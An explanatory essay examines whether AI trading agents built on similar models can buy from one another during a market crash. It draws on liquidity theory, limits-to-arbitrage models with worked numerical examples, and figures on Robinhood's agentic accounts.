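# Can similarly trained AI trading agents provide liquidity to each other in a crash?

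## What providing liquidity in a crash requires

Liquidity is how easily an owner can sell an asset quickly without moving its price much. It depends on someone being willing to buy. In a crash, many owners want to sell at once and buyers are scarce, so the price falls until enough buyers appear. Liquidity providers are the traders who take the other side of urgent orders. Some do this for a living, and others are ordinary investors who think an asset has become cheap.

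Some of the orders now come from AI trading agents, which are programs that decide and place trades using a language model or a policy learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward). Many run on the same few models and take in much the same data. If they also share rules for cutting losses, they may all try to sell in the same hour, and it is unclear who would then buy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a public warning from the Bank of England in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

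### How a sale moves a price

Most stock exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of traders' offers to buy or sell, each with a price and a number of shares. The highest price anyone will pay is the best bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the best ask, and the gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Market depth is the number of shares listed at prices close to the best bid and best ask.

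Take an invented company whose shares are worth $100 each on their expected future payments. That $100 is the fundamental value, as distinct from whatever the current price happens to be. The cheapest seller asks $100.05. The buy orders might look like this on two different days:

| Price offered | Shares wanted, calm day | Shares wanted, thin day |
|---|---|---|
| $99.95 | 300 | 0 |
| $99.90 | 500 | 0 |
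| $99.50 | 400 | 100 |
| $98.00 | 1,000 | 200 |
| $95.00 | 2,000 | 300 |
| $90.00 | 3,000 | 500 |

On the calm day, a fund sends an order to sell 1,000 shares immediately at whatever price it can get. It sells 300 at $99.95, 500 at $99.90 and the last 200 at $99.50, for an average of about $99.84. The best bid has dropped by 45 cents, which is the order's price impact. On the thin day, the same order uses up all the bids at $99.50, $98 and $95, and the fund sells the remaining 400 shares at $90. The average is $94.05, and the last trade is 10% below fundamental value, although nothing about the company has changed.

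Many of the bids near the top of a calm book come from market makers, firms that post buy and sell orders at the same time to earn the spread. A market maker that buys 300 shares at $99.95 hopes to sell them at $100.05 a few seconds later and make $30. If the best price it can get falls to $98 before then, it has lost $585. The Information's *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* explains that the business works best when customers' orders are unlikely to signal a broader market move. When orders do look like the start of such a move, market makers have good reason to cancel or lower their bids, which turns the calm book into the thin one.

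Leverage, which means holding a position partly with borrowed money, is often why the fund cannot wait. The share of the position that a trader must fund with its own capital is the margin. Suppose the fund put up $25 for each $100 share and borrowed the other $75. If the price falls 10% to $90, the fund loses $10 of its $25, or 40% of its capital, and its lender may demand cash or a sale.

In a flash crash, prices collapse within minutes and largely recover soon afterwards. The best-known one hit US markets in May 2010 and, according to Wang and Saxena, briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars. Other crashes take weeks, so a buyer can act slowly but needs enough money to withstand further falls.

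### A view, free capital and an order in time

On the thin day described earlier, when the last trade was at $90, anyone buying at that price must believe it is too low. That is hard to judge, because a falling price is evidence that the company may be worth less. The sellers may have learned that its accounts are false, in which case $90 is far too much. A trader who always assumed so would never buy during a fall, but ignoring the possibility would mean owning many failing companies. The more doubt there is, the larger the price discount, which is how far the price must fall below fundamental value before enough buyers appear.

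The buyer also needs capital it is free to use. This excludes money tied up in other shares, pledged to a lender, or blocked by a risk rule, which automatically cuts or stops a position when losses or volatility (the size of price swings) pass a threshold. The buyer must have enough capital to hold its position through further price falls. If the price drops to $80 before returning to $100, a buyer forced to sell at $80 makes the crash worse.

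The buy order also has to be in the book when the seller arrives, or reach it within seconds in a flash crash and within days in a slow one. A buyer who bids $99 the next morning doesn't help a fund that has already sold at $90.

A buyer in a crash needs a view of what the shares are worth, money to buy them and the ability to act quickly. Lacking any one of these is enough to keep a buyer out. A pension fund may have the right view and plenty of cash but act too slowly because its committee meets once a month. A leveraged hedge fund may see the bargain at once but have no money left to buy. A fast market maker can have speed and money but no opinion on what the company is worth, so it will not hold the shares for long. The discussion below applies each of the three requirements to AI trading agents.

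### Language models and learned policies

An agent built on a language model works in a loop, which *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) divides into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. The agent takes in prices, news and sometimes charts, and retrieves stored notes on earlier trades. The model then writes out its reasoning and picks an action. Another component turns the action into orders, subject to risk limits, and the outcome goes into memory. Some designs copy a trading firm by assigning analyst, researcher, trader and risk roles to different instances of a model, which debate before the system acts.

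Much of the research on AI trading agents is of little use for understanding crashes. Xia and colleagues collected 185 studies published up to September 2026. In 80 of them, the system made trading decisions and the researchers evaluated the results using past data, a simulation or live trading. Only 47 of those 80 reported explicit transaction costs. Leaving those costs out amounts to assuming that the agent can trade at or near the listed price, which it can't do on a day when few others are willing to trade.

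Reinforcement learning needs no text. A program starts with more or less random trades in a simulated or historical market and receives a score after each one, for instance the profit minus a penalty for large losses. It then adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many rounds it has a policy, a rule that maps what it observes (prices, order book, its own holdings) to an order. The policy depends heavily on the designer's choice of score and on the training market. A heavy penalty for losses will tend to produce a policy that sells early and buys late, and a policy trained only in calm markets has had no chance to learn what a thin order book is like.

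The two kinds of agent have begun to overlap, because developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

### What "similarly trained" can mean

The most similar agents are two that run on the same version of the same model. Even these may place different orders in response to the same falling price, because, as Ren and colleagues note, the decisions of language-model agents are not reliably repeatable on identical inputs. This variation may not amount to a difference of opinion. If each copy chooses to sell seven times in ten, both lean towards selling and their orders differ only by chance. The copies also change together, because the vendor of a hosted model can update it for all its users. An agent may therefore respond to a fall differently from the way it did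 last month, even if its owner changed nothing.

Models of the same family, which come from one developer and share most of their training, are one step further apart. Models from different developers can still overlap in their training, since much of the public text available for it is the same for everyone. This overlap may give models a shared prior, a tendency to interpret the same facts in the same way. Researchers have measured that tendency across developers and found it well above zero.

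Software and prompts (a model's written instructions) can make agents alike even when their models differ. According to Wang and Saxena, builders copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds, and the most widely used academic design has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two agents with different models but the same code might query the same feed at the same minute every morning, which would make the timing of their orders alike as much as their views.

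A common risk rule is a different sort of likeness, because it can sit outside the model altogether. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates agents that manage money for retail clients and keeps shared views apart from shared automation. One of the rules in the simulation is a volatility target, which multiplies an agent's risky holdings by

min(1, target volatility ÷ measured volatility).

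With a volatility target of 12%, an agent holds its full position when measured volatility is 12%. If measured volatility doubles to 24%, the agent sells half its shares, regardless of how its model values them. Another rule halves the position once a client's loss from the peak exceeds 15%, and restores it when the loss shrinks to 7.5%. Two agents whose valuations differ for every company will still sell at the same time if they use the same rule and measure the same volatility. The agents may well value the shares above the market price, but they are short of capital they are free to use.

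### Advice, approval and full autonomy

How much this matters in a crash depends on who places the order. A person may ask a chatbot whether to sell and then decide. An agent may prepare a trade and wait for its owner to approve it, or it may trade by itself within limits its owner has set.

The US brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in late May 2026, and on 29 September it announced agents built into the app. Robinhood (2026) says that customers must approve each trade by default but can switch this requirement off at any time. It also announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock, such as searching for opportunities overnight.

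These settings matter a lot in a crash at three in the morning. An agent that needs approval may find a bargain but have to wait until its owner wakes up, by which time a flash crash is over. With approval off, the agent can trade while most people are asleep, which makes it a more useful potential buyer, but it can equally well sell. Its buying power is also limited, because a Robinhood agent can use only the money in a dedicated account. This restriction protects the customer from a runaway agent, but once the money is spent, the agent cannot buy more until somebody adds cash.

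Many customers have not gone that far. In July 2026 The Information described Robinhood's agentic accounts as largely a place for experiments, and a company vice president said some customers appeared to use them mainly for research. If enough investors ask the same model the same question, advice alone can still push them in the same direction, though more slowly.

### How widely investors use agents

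Robinhood had more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July 2026 and more than 150,000 by late September. The company has roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*), so about one in two hundred had opened such an account by late September. Roberts adds that the brokers and crypto firms eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents.

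The sums are smaller still. Robinhood's chief executive said on its October earnings call that agentic accounts held over $250 million, according to the transcript *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. That was around 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The average agentic account held roughly $1,700, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. Robinhood's older automated investing service, which manages portfolios for a fee, had already attracted $1.6 billion by late April.

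In its announcement, Robinhood reports nearly 30 million uses a day of its tools, which include market data as well as trading. Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" that many times a day on the platform, but the figure works out to about 200 a day for each account, which looks much more like software checking prices than making trades.

AI advice reaches far more people. Kohli cites a March 2026 Investing.com survey in which 62% of 938 US investors reported using AI tools for investment decisions, and 22% used them for help with portfolio decisions. People who answer a financial website's survey may be keener on such tools than investors in general.

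The available figures on model use cover AI in general, not trading specifically. Kohli reports that a single provider accounted for 80.5% of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026. Among businesses that pay for models, three providers took 88% of the spending, according to a 2025 estimate. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and four equal providers score 0.25. Chatbot use scores 0.66 and business spending about 0.28. Trading agents may not follow either pattern, but the choice inside Robinhood's app is also narrow. The demonstration Roberts saw offered three models from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, is free to use until the end of the year, which will presumably draw many beginners to the same model.

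None of these figures measures the agents' share of trading volume, and there seems to be no reliable public estimate of it for Robinhood or for the market as a whole. Account counts can't be used to estimate it, since a small account may trade more than a large one. Kohli replays past crashes with agents holding 10% of the market, but that figure is an assumption about a possible future. Even the trading firms that fill Robinhood's orders probably had little information about the agents in July, The Information reported. Market makers will find the agents' orders harder to profit from if agents act on news faster than people do, but may welcome those orders if the agents' strategies are easy to predict.

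## When identical traders can still trade with each other

A common worry about AI trading agents is that when they all want to sell, nobody will be left to buy. Rickards (2026) argues in *When the Robots All Sell*, an investment newsletter piece, that agents will place the same orders because they have overlapping training data, the same news and the same stop-loss limits (losses at which they automatically sell). An earlier version of the argument appears in *Liquidity Black Holes*, where Persaud (2003) imagined a market in which everyone uses the same information in the same way, so they all buy together and all sell together. He argued that adding more such traders would not make the market more liquid, while a market of only two people with opposite aims could be very liquid. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England is more cautious, saying in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents could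 amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same triggers.

Every sale has a buyer, even when traders are alike, but their similarity affects the price. The economist Blake LeBaron simulated markets in which traders' strategies grow alike before a crash. In a passage quoted in *Diversity* (Jovanovich, 2008), he explains that sellers then struggle to find buyers, so the price has to drop a long way before somebody takes the shares. How far it drops depends on what the traders have in common, and a shared opinion is not enough to stop them trading.

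### Trade between agents that agree

Suppose agents A and B are copies of one model. Both value a share at $100 and both dislike risk. A has 200 more shares than it wants at that price, perhaps because its owner has just moved them into the account. B has exactly the number it wants.

Variance, the usual measure of risk, grows with the square of a holding, so two surpluses of 100 shares carry half as much total risk as one surplus of 200. Suppose each agent considers the risk on a surplus of x shares as bad as losing ½ × $0.01 × x², which is $200 for 200 shares and $50 for 100. A has a surplus of 200 shares, B has none, and both expect a share to be worth $100. If A sells B 100 shares at $99, A gives up $100 of expected value but reduces its risk by the equivalent of $150. B gains $100 of expected value and takes on risk equivalent to $50. Each is $50 better off, although they agree about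 the shares' value and risk.

Sanford Grossman and Merton Miller built a theory of liquidity on trades of this kind in *Liquidity and Market Structure* (1988). In their model, a seller arrives before the investor who will want the shares, and market makers hold them in between. The market makers have the same expectations and dislike of risk as everyone else, but they buy because the discount compensates them for the risk of holding the shares.

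The size of the discount follows in a few steps. Write k for risk aversion multiplied by variance, and d for the discount. A trader who buys x shares gains

d × x − ½ × k × x².

Each extra share adds d to the expected profit and about k × x to the cost of risk. The trader therefore buys until the two are equal, at x = d ÷ k. If N traders do this and S shares need a home, then N × d ÷ k = S, which gives

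discount = (risk aversion × variance × shares to absorb) ÷ number of absorbing traders.

Grossman and Miller count the seller as one of the absorbing traders, since it can keep some of the shares, but this hardly matters when N is large.

Now let a fund sell 5,000 shares, worth $100 each, in a market of 100 identical agents, with k at $0.01 per share.

| What the agents do | Agents buying | Shares to absorb | Shares per buyer | Discount |
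|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are free to buy | 100 | 5,000 | 50 | $0.50 |
| 80 withdraw | 20 | 5,000 | 250 | $2.50 |
| 80 withdraw and sell 100 shares each | 20 | 13,000 | 650 | $6.50 |

The agents' valuation is $100 in every row. The discount is five times as large when 80 of them withdraw, and thirteen times as large when those 80 also sell. A rule that only stopped them from selling would bring the discount back to $2.50. They would have to buy to bring it down to $0.50.

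The discount also rises with variance. If volatility doubles, variance quadruples, and the discount in the top row rises to $2 even though no agent has withdrawn. The formula ignores how much cash buyers have. Each of the 20 remaining agents needs over $60,000 to buy 650 shares at $93.50, and if some have less, the price must fall further.

In Grossman and Miller's model, standing ready to trade is costly, so market makers enter only until their expected earnings no longer cover that cost. A long calm period with little demand for their services may therefore leave few of them to buy when a crash comes.

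### Why new information need not cause trade

A famous theorem in Milgrom and Stokey (1982), *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, seems to suggest the opposite. In their example, a grain trader receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no one will agree to take the other side if the trader tries to speculate on the report.

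Their traders are risk-averse and have already traded to a Pareto-optimal allocation, where no further exchange could help one of them without hurting another. They may hold different views about the crop, but they agree on how to interpret evidence about it. It is also common knowledge that any proposed trade is acceptable to everyone involved, meaning that each trader knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

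Milgrom and Stokey give a numerical example that we can picture as a $1 bet on a harvest. Trader A wins if the harvest is good, and trader B wins if it is poor. There are five possible crop reports, and neither trader can tell all of them apart.

| Actual report | Chance of a good harvest | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
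| 4 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Reports 2 and 4 are each twice as likely as report 3. If the actual report is 3, A knows only that it is 3 or 4, so A thinks a good harvest is two-thirds likely. B knows only that it is 2 or 3, so B thinks a poor harvest is two-thirds likely. If neither thinks any further, both accept the bet.

But B's willingness to bet is evidence about the report. A can work out that B would refuse on seeing "4 or 5", because B would reason that A turns the bet down after report 5, so A's acceptance would point to report 4 and a probable good harvest. If B accepts, A can therefore rule out report 4. That leaves report 3, which gives even odds, and a risk-averse trader has no reason to take an even bet. B can reason in the same way from the other end, so the bet never happens.

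This does not contradict Grossman and Miller, because the Pareto-optimal starting point excludes the trades they describe. When A in the earlier example held 200 shares too many, a sale to B could make both better off. Milgrom and Stokey assume that all such sales have already taken place, which leaves only bets. In a crash, losses and demands for cash keep creating new reasons to sell other than betting.

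Even for bets, whether trading continues depends on traders' attitudes to risk. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) compares two standard assumptions about these attitudes in a market where traders learn from the price. If traders are equally willing to risk $1,000 whether they are rich or poor, trading volume falls to zero. If they are instead willing to risk a constant fraction of their wealth, some trading continues.

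Copies of one model probably agree more than people do on how to interpret evidence, so they should bet against each other less. But they may not work through what another agent's offer implies, and an agent that doesn't may keep accepting bets that the theorem rules out.

The theorem's logic still affects buyers in a crash, since they rarely know why somebody is selling. *Tantrums in the fog*, a 2026 article from City St George's in London, describes a case in the US bond market. Interest rates rose, homeowners became slower to repay their mortgages early, and the risk rules of the firms servicing those mortgages required them to sell government bonds. Thousands of firms acted on the same signal. Bargain-hunters had the money to buy, but many held back because they couldn't tell how much more selling was coming. An agent that uses the same risk rule as the sellers might guess better than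 an outsider why they are selling, but it can only act on that guess if the rule leaves it free to buy.

### Trade that comes from disagreement

*The more we know, the less we agree* notes that heavy trading commonly follows public announcements, when everybody has just received the same information. Harris and Raviv (1993), in *Differences of Opinion Make a Horse Race*, explain this by dropping the assumption that traders interpret evidence alike. Their traders start with the same beliefs and see the same news. They agree on whether the news is good or bad, but one group reacts more strongly than the other. After enough bad news, the group that reacts less strongly values the shares more highly and buys them. Each group is sure its own interpretation is right, so an offer from the other group does not make it suspicious.

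This kind of trade requires traders to interpret information differently, and shared training might remove that difference. In the model in *Diverse Beliefs* (2010), investors who are equally patient and have the same beliefs never trade. Broadly, the more their beliefs differ, the more they trade.

However, more trading doesn't necessarily mean a smaller fall in price. In the example of the fund selling 5,000 shares to 100 agents, suppose bad news has lowered every agent's valuation to $94. The fund's shares sell at $93.50. Now suppose instead that 50 agents value the shares at $96 and the other 50 at $92. With the same formula for demand, the optimists buy 250 shares each and the pessimists sell 150 each. Together, the optimists buy 12,500 shares, 5,000 from the fund and 7,500 from the pessimists. The price is again $93.50, because it depends only on the average valuation when everyone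 is free to trade.

Disagreement may also keep the agents' average valuation near fundamental value. If their mistakes are unrelated, some will value the shares too low and others too high, and these errors can offset each other, but a mistake they all make remains in the average.

Limits on trading change this result. An investor who owns no shares can bet on a fall only by selling short, which means borrowing shares and selling them. In Hong and Stein (1999), *Differences of Opinion, Rational Arbitrage and Market Crashes*, some pessimists can't sell short, so they stay out of the market while prices are high, and their bad news stays hidden. When the optimists give up and sell, the pessimists may become the buyers who stop the fall. But if they don't buy after a modest drop, everyone else learns how bad their information was, and the price drops further. So a market with a wide range of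 opinions can also crash, even though it still has potential buyers who disagree with the sellers.

### Opinions, holdings and constraints

In Grossman and Miller's setting, the highest price that an agent would willingly pay for one more share is roughly

its valuation − k × its surplus shares.

Two agents have a reason to trade when this figure differs between them, and they can trade if the one with the higher figure is free to buy. An agent's opinion is its valuation, and its holdings determine the surplus. Its constraints are whatever stops it from buying or forces it to sell regardless of the figure: a lack of cash, a lender's demand, a risk rule, or investors who withdraw their money.

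Similar opinions mainly affect where the price settles. If all 100 agents wrongly decide that the $100 share is worth $90, the fund sells at $89.50. That is a bad price, but the sale still costs the fund only 50 cents relative to the agents' valuation, as it did before. Persaud similarly distinguishes a price that jumps on surprising news, which can happen in a market that works well, from a fall that causes more selling and further falls.

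If every agent has the same opinion and the same surplus, none has a reason to trade with another, and bad news can lower the price without a single sale. When only one of them needs cash, the others will still buy from it at a small discount. But if the price falls, all of them lose money at the same time, which may leave them all short of capital.

Similar constraints leave fewer traders to absorb the shares being sold. The constrained traders can also sell, adding to the shares the others must absorb, as the 80 agents in the worked example did.

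Rickards's account doesn't distinguish similar opinions, which overlapping training would produce, from shared constraints, such as identical stop-loss limits. Persaud's evidence has a similar weakness. He compared weekly price changes with later trading in US futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) during the decade up to 2002. After prices fell, traders tended to sell currency futures but, less consistently, to buy bond futures. Persaud attributes the difference to diversity, but he ranks currency markets as the least diverse in their traders, their instruments and their risk management, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

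### When nobody is on the other side

Experiments confirm that copies of one model will trade with each other when they have different reasons to. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) describes a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running on the same model. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum, spread evenly from $0.75 to $3.25. The ideal outcome was six trades per round at around $2. Copies of GPT-5.4 mini averaged between 5.5 and 6.2 trades and captured up to 91% of the possible gains. Copies of the larger GPT-5.4 averaged 2.2 to 3.8 trades, and in their worst round they captured 36% of the possible gains.

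The larger model's copies often improved their offers one cent at a time instead of accepting the best price available. This shared habit of haggling prevented trades that would have benefited both sides. The experiment shows that a willing buyer with money may still fail to trade if it waits for a slightly better price. The researchers assigned the private values and there was no crash, so the experiment didn't test how agents would value a falling share.

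Trading among copies also doesn't keep prices near fundamental value. In simulated asset markets, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found bubbles followed by crashes both when all agents ran on one model and when several models competed. Trading tended to be heaviest around the peak, when the price was well above fundamental value.

The claim that identical agents leave nobody to buy when one of them sells is therefore true under narrower conditions than its supporters suggest. At a price near fundamental value, it holds if all the agents undervalue the shares in the same way, or if those that want to buy cannot. In both cases, traders outside the group must also be too few, too slow or too short of money to take the shares. Otherwise a seller that needs cash can find a buyer, even among identical agents.

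In the worked example, a single free agent with enough capital would buy all 5,000 shares from the fund at a discount of $50. If no one is free to buy, the formula has no solution, because the sale cannot happen at any price.

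## Why arbitrage capital leaves when prices are lowest

Arbitrageurs buy what looks too cheap and sell what looks too expensive. An unconstrained trader with enough capital would always buy a fallen share at some discount, but the arbitrageurs most likely to buy it have often already bought it at a higher price and lost money. Research on the "limits to arbitrage" explains why they may buy too little, wait too long or sell at the bottom. In their survey of this research, Gromb and Vayanos list what holds arbitrageurs back: risk, the cost of short selling, limits on borrowing, and limits on the money investors will entrust to them.

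### A correct trade can lose money first

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example from German bond futures. Suppose two identical contracts trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and leaves deposits totaling 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. The prices must eventually meet, so the trade will earn 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must pay 5,000 marks immediately. If it has enough spare cash, it still makes its profit later, but otherwise it may have to close the trade at a loss, even though its judgment was right.

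Prices can move the wrong way because of noise traders, investors who mistake worthless signals for information. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, show that noise traders can lower a price merely by being unpredictable. In their model, two assets pay the same fixed dividend. One always costs 1. The other is in fixed supply, so its price depends on demand, and the noise traders' opinion of it changes at random. An arbitrageur who buys it must sell one period later, when the noise traders may be gloomier still. This danger is noise-trader risk, and De Long and colleagues find that it lowers the price by

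2γμ²σ² ÷ [r(1 + r)²],

where γ is risk aversion, μ is the noise traders' share of the market, σ² is the variance of their mistakes and r is the interest rate. If their share doubles, this part of the discount quadruples. The dividends themselves carry no risk at all.

Noise traders' mistakes have to affect the whole market to pose a serious risk to arbitrageurs. If noise traders misjudged many small assets in unrelated ways, arbitrageurs could spread their money across those assets and avoid most of the risk. AI trading agents might make market-wide mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven language models each responded to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and fundamental value. The remaining trades were more alike among the more capable models.

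Noise-trader risk also depends on how long an arbitrageur can wait. According to De Long and colleagues, it is an important deterrent only if the mistaken beliefs last about as long as the arbitrageur's horizon or longer. An agent that can hold shares for a month faces little risk from a fall that reverses in twenty minutes. A six-week fall is far more dangerous for an agent whose owner reviews its results every Friday.

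### How withdrawals lower the price

Shleifer and Vishny argue that an arbitrageur's horizon may be short because most of the money belongs to clients. The clients don't understand the strategy well enough to judge it, so they look at past returns. A loss may mean the arbitrageur was unlucky or incompetent, so withdrawing some money can be rational.

The model has three dates. Arbitrageurs know the asset's fundamental value, V, but their clients do not. Noise traders are too pessimistic at dates 1 and 2, so they spend only V − S₁ on the asset at date 1 and V − S₂ at date 2, where S₁ and S₂ are the noise-trader shocks. At date 3 everyone learns V, and the price returns to it.

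Arbitrageurs start with funds F₁ and invest D₁ of them at date 1. If the price is still too low at date 2, they invest everything they have left, F₂, because a certain profit is only one date away. There is one unit of the asset, so its price equals the total amount that people spend on it:

p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁

p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂

The clients' reaction determines F₂:

F₂ = F₁ − a × D₁ × (1 − p₂/p₁)

The expression in brackets is the fraction of their investment that the arbitrageurs have lost, and a measures how strongly clients react. When a is 1, the funds shrink only by the loss. When a is 2, clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost.

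Suppose V = 1, S₁ = 0.3, S₂ = 0.4 and F₁ = 0.2, all in billions of dollars. The arbitrageurs invest everything at date 1, so D₁ is also 0.2 and p₁ is 0.9. They own 22.2% of the asset. Shleifer and Vishny calculate the date 2 results for a = 1.2, and the other rows below use the same equations.

| a | Clients' response to each $1 lost | Funds at date 2 | Price at date 2 | Share of the asset held | Return from date 2 to date 3 |
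|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replace the $1 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 25.0% | 25% |
| 1 | Do nothing | 0.171 | 0.77 | 22.2% | 30% |
| 1.2 | Withdraw $0.20 | 0.164 | 0.76 | 21.4% | 31% |
| 2 | Withdraw $1 | 0.120 | 0.72 | 16.7% | 39% |
| 3 | Withdraw $2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 67% |

Withdrawals lower the price, and a lower price causes more withdrawals. With a = 2, if the arbitrageurs still had 0.2 to invest at date 2, the price would be 0.80. That is a loss of 11%, which would shrink their funds by 22% to about 0.156. They could then support a price of only about 0.756, so the loss would be larger and more clients would leave. The process settles at a price of 0.72, where the loss is 20% and the funds have shrunk by 40%.

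When a is 3, the price falls by a third and the arbitrageurs lose all their funds, so they cannot invest when the return is the highest in the table. If S₂ were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the price would be 0.75, so the extra $50 million of pessimism lowers the price by $150 million.

Arbitrageurs who expect trouble can keep some cash back. When a, the sensitivity of client withdrawals to losses, is 1.2, they do so if the chance of a deeper shock is above 35%. If that chance is 50%, they invest only 0.174 at date 1, which lowers the first price from 0.90 to 0.874 but raises the second from 0.764 to 0.777. When a is 3, they invest everything only if the chance is below about 17%. Arbitrageurs are therefore wiped out completely only if their clients are quick to leave and they themselves thought a deeper fall unlikely.

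Shleifer and Vishny cite commercial bank shares in 1990 and 1991 as a real example. Investors who specialized in cheap shares bought heavily as prices fell, but prices kept falling. Many of these investors lost most of the money they managed and had to sell their shares. Bank shares later earned very high returns, but many of these investors' funds had closed by then. The account includes no measurements, so it can't show how much of the fall the forced sales caused.

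Banning withdrawals would keep investors' money in a fund. Some hedge funds do this for one to three years, and closed-end funds never have to repay investors on demand. But clients dislike being stuck with a bad manager, and in 1993 closed-end funds held $20.1 billion of US shares, compared with $617 billion in ordinary mutual funds.

Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, found evidence against part of the theory. They sorted shares by how much each price moved for reasons specific to the company, since this risk should deter arbitrageurs. Limits to arbitrage helped explain why some shares stay too expensive, but not why others stay too cheap. This is a problem for using the theory to explain crashes, in which shares become too cheap. However, they studied lasting patterns, such as the high returns on small, cheap companies, which may have little to do with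 a few weeks of forced selling.

### Waiting for other buyers

Arbitrageurs may hold back even when they have enough money together to correct a price. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) models arbitrageurs who learn of a mispricing one after another, without knowing whether they found out before or after the others. The price corrects only after a critical share of them have traded, because other investors absorb smaller orders without changing their view of what the asset is worth.

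A position is costly to hold in the meantime. It ties up capital and exposes the arbitrageur to risk, so buying long before the others is expensive, while buying after them means missing the recovery. Each arbitrageur buys when

chance of a correction per day × size of the mispricing = holding cost per day.

If the discount is 10% and the holding cost is 0.5% a day, an arbitrageur waits until it thinks the chance of a correction has reached 5% a day. But the correction depends on other arbitrageurs, who are also waiting, so each has reason to wait even longer. Abreu and Brunnermeier call the uncertainty about when others will act synchronization risk.

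How quickly the news spreads among arbitrageurs decides whether they wait at all. If such mispricings are rare, the model implies delay only when, roughly,

holding cost per day × days until the critical share has noticed > size of the mispricing.

With the same figures, the early arbitrageurs wait if the critical share needs more than 20 days to notice the discount, and buy at once if it needs less. A larger discount makes waiting less attractive, so the threshold rises to 40 days when the discount is 20%.

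*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) applies the same reasoning to overpriced shares. Arbitrageurs keep holding them, hoping to sell just before everyone else. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran a large hedge fund and knew that technology shares were overvalued, explained afterwards why he had not sold sooner: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." A sudden price drop or a news item, even one that contains little information, can end the waiting by giving everyone the same moment to sell. If too few arbitrageurs sell then, the price recovers and those who sold buy back in.

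### Not knowing how many others have the same idea

An arbitrageur may also misjudge how many others are making the same trade. *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (Stein, 2009) describes this crowding problem. It is worst for strategies that lack an independent estimate of value (an "anchor") that the trader could use to decide when to stop.

In a simple example, a share has dropped from $100 to $90, and agents buy it because similar drops have usually reversed. Each purchase raises the price by 20 cents. Every agent expects 50 agents to buy, which would bring the price back to $100. If only 20 buy, the price reaches $94. If 100 buy, it reaches $110, and the agents now own an overpriced share that will probably fall again. An agent that values the share at $100 and refuses to pay more avoids this mistake, because it can tell from the price how much of the discount is left.

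An anchor protects a buyer less after the purchase, because the buyer cannot tell from the price how many other owners bought for the same reason, or how many would have to sell after a further loss. Quantitative hedge funds learned this in August 2007, when many with similar positions lost money within days.

Counting a model's users would not be enough either. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that funds with quite different models can still buy and sell the same assets together if they use similar data and pursue similar goals. Other traders would need to know who holds which assets, and few owners publish that.

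### What a shared model changes

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, all the arbitrageurs in a market take the same position, so they lose money on the same day and their clients leave together. If trading agents shared an AI model, this assumption would hold for more buyers, including some who might otherwise have arrived later with fresh money.

Prices can fall less if some arbitrageurs wait to buy. In the example with a = 3, suppose that half the arbitrageurs buy only at date 2, perhaps because they insist on a deeper discount. At date 1, noise traders spend 0.7 and the early arbitrageurs spend 0.1, so the price is 0.80. At date 2, noise traders spend 0.6 and the early and late arbitrageurs spend 0.1 each, so the price is still 0.80. The early buyers have lost nothing, so their clients stay. All the arbitrageurs agree on the asset's value and have the same total funds as before, but the lowest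 price is 0.80 instead of 0.60. However, the price at date 1 is lower than the 0.90 it would have been if they had all bought then.

Acting together can also help, because it removes the reason to wait for others. Copies of one model that read the same news may all notice a discount within minutes. That would cut the 30 days in the earlier example to almost nothing and give each agent reason to buy at once. In the 2003 model, too, the bubble disappears as the differences in what arbitrageurs know approach zero. If agents sold overpriced shares as soon as they noticed them, prices would have less far to fall in some crashes. However, not all the agents would get the old price. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that when too many orders arrive together, some go through only at the corrected price.

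Whether simultaneous buying helps depends largely on how much money the buyers have. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume arbitrageurs can jointly correct the price, while Shleifer and Vishny assume they cannot. If the arbitrageurs in the numerical example had started with $400 million instead of $200 million, they could have spent $300 million at date 1 and kept the rest for date 2. The price would have stayed at 1 throughout, and no client would have seen a loss. If they buy together at date 1 with only $200 million, they have nothing left for the larger shock.

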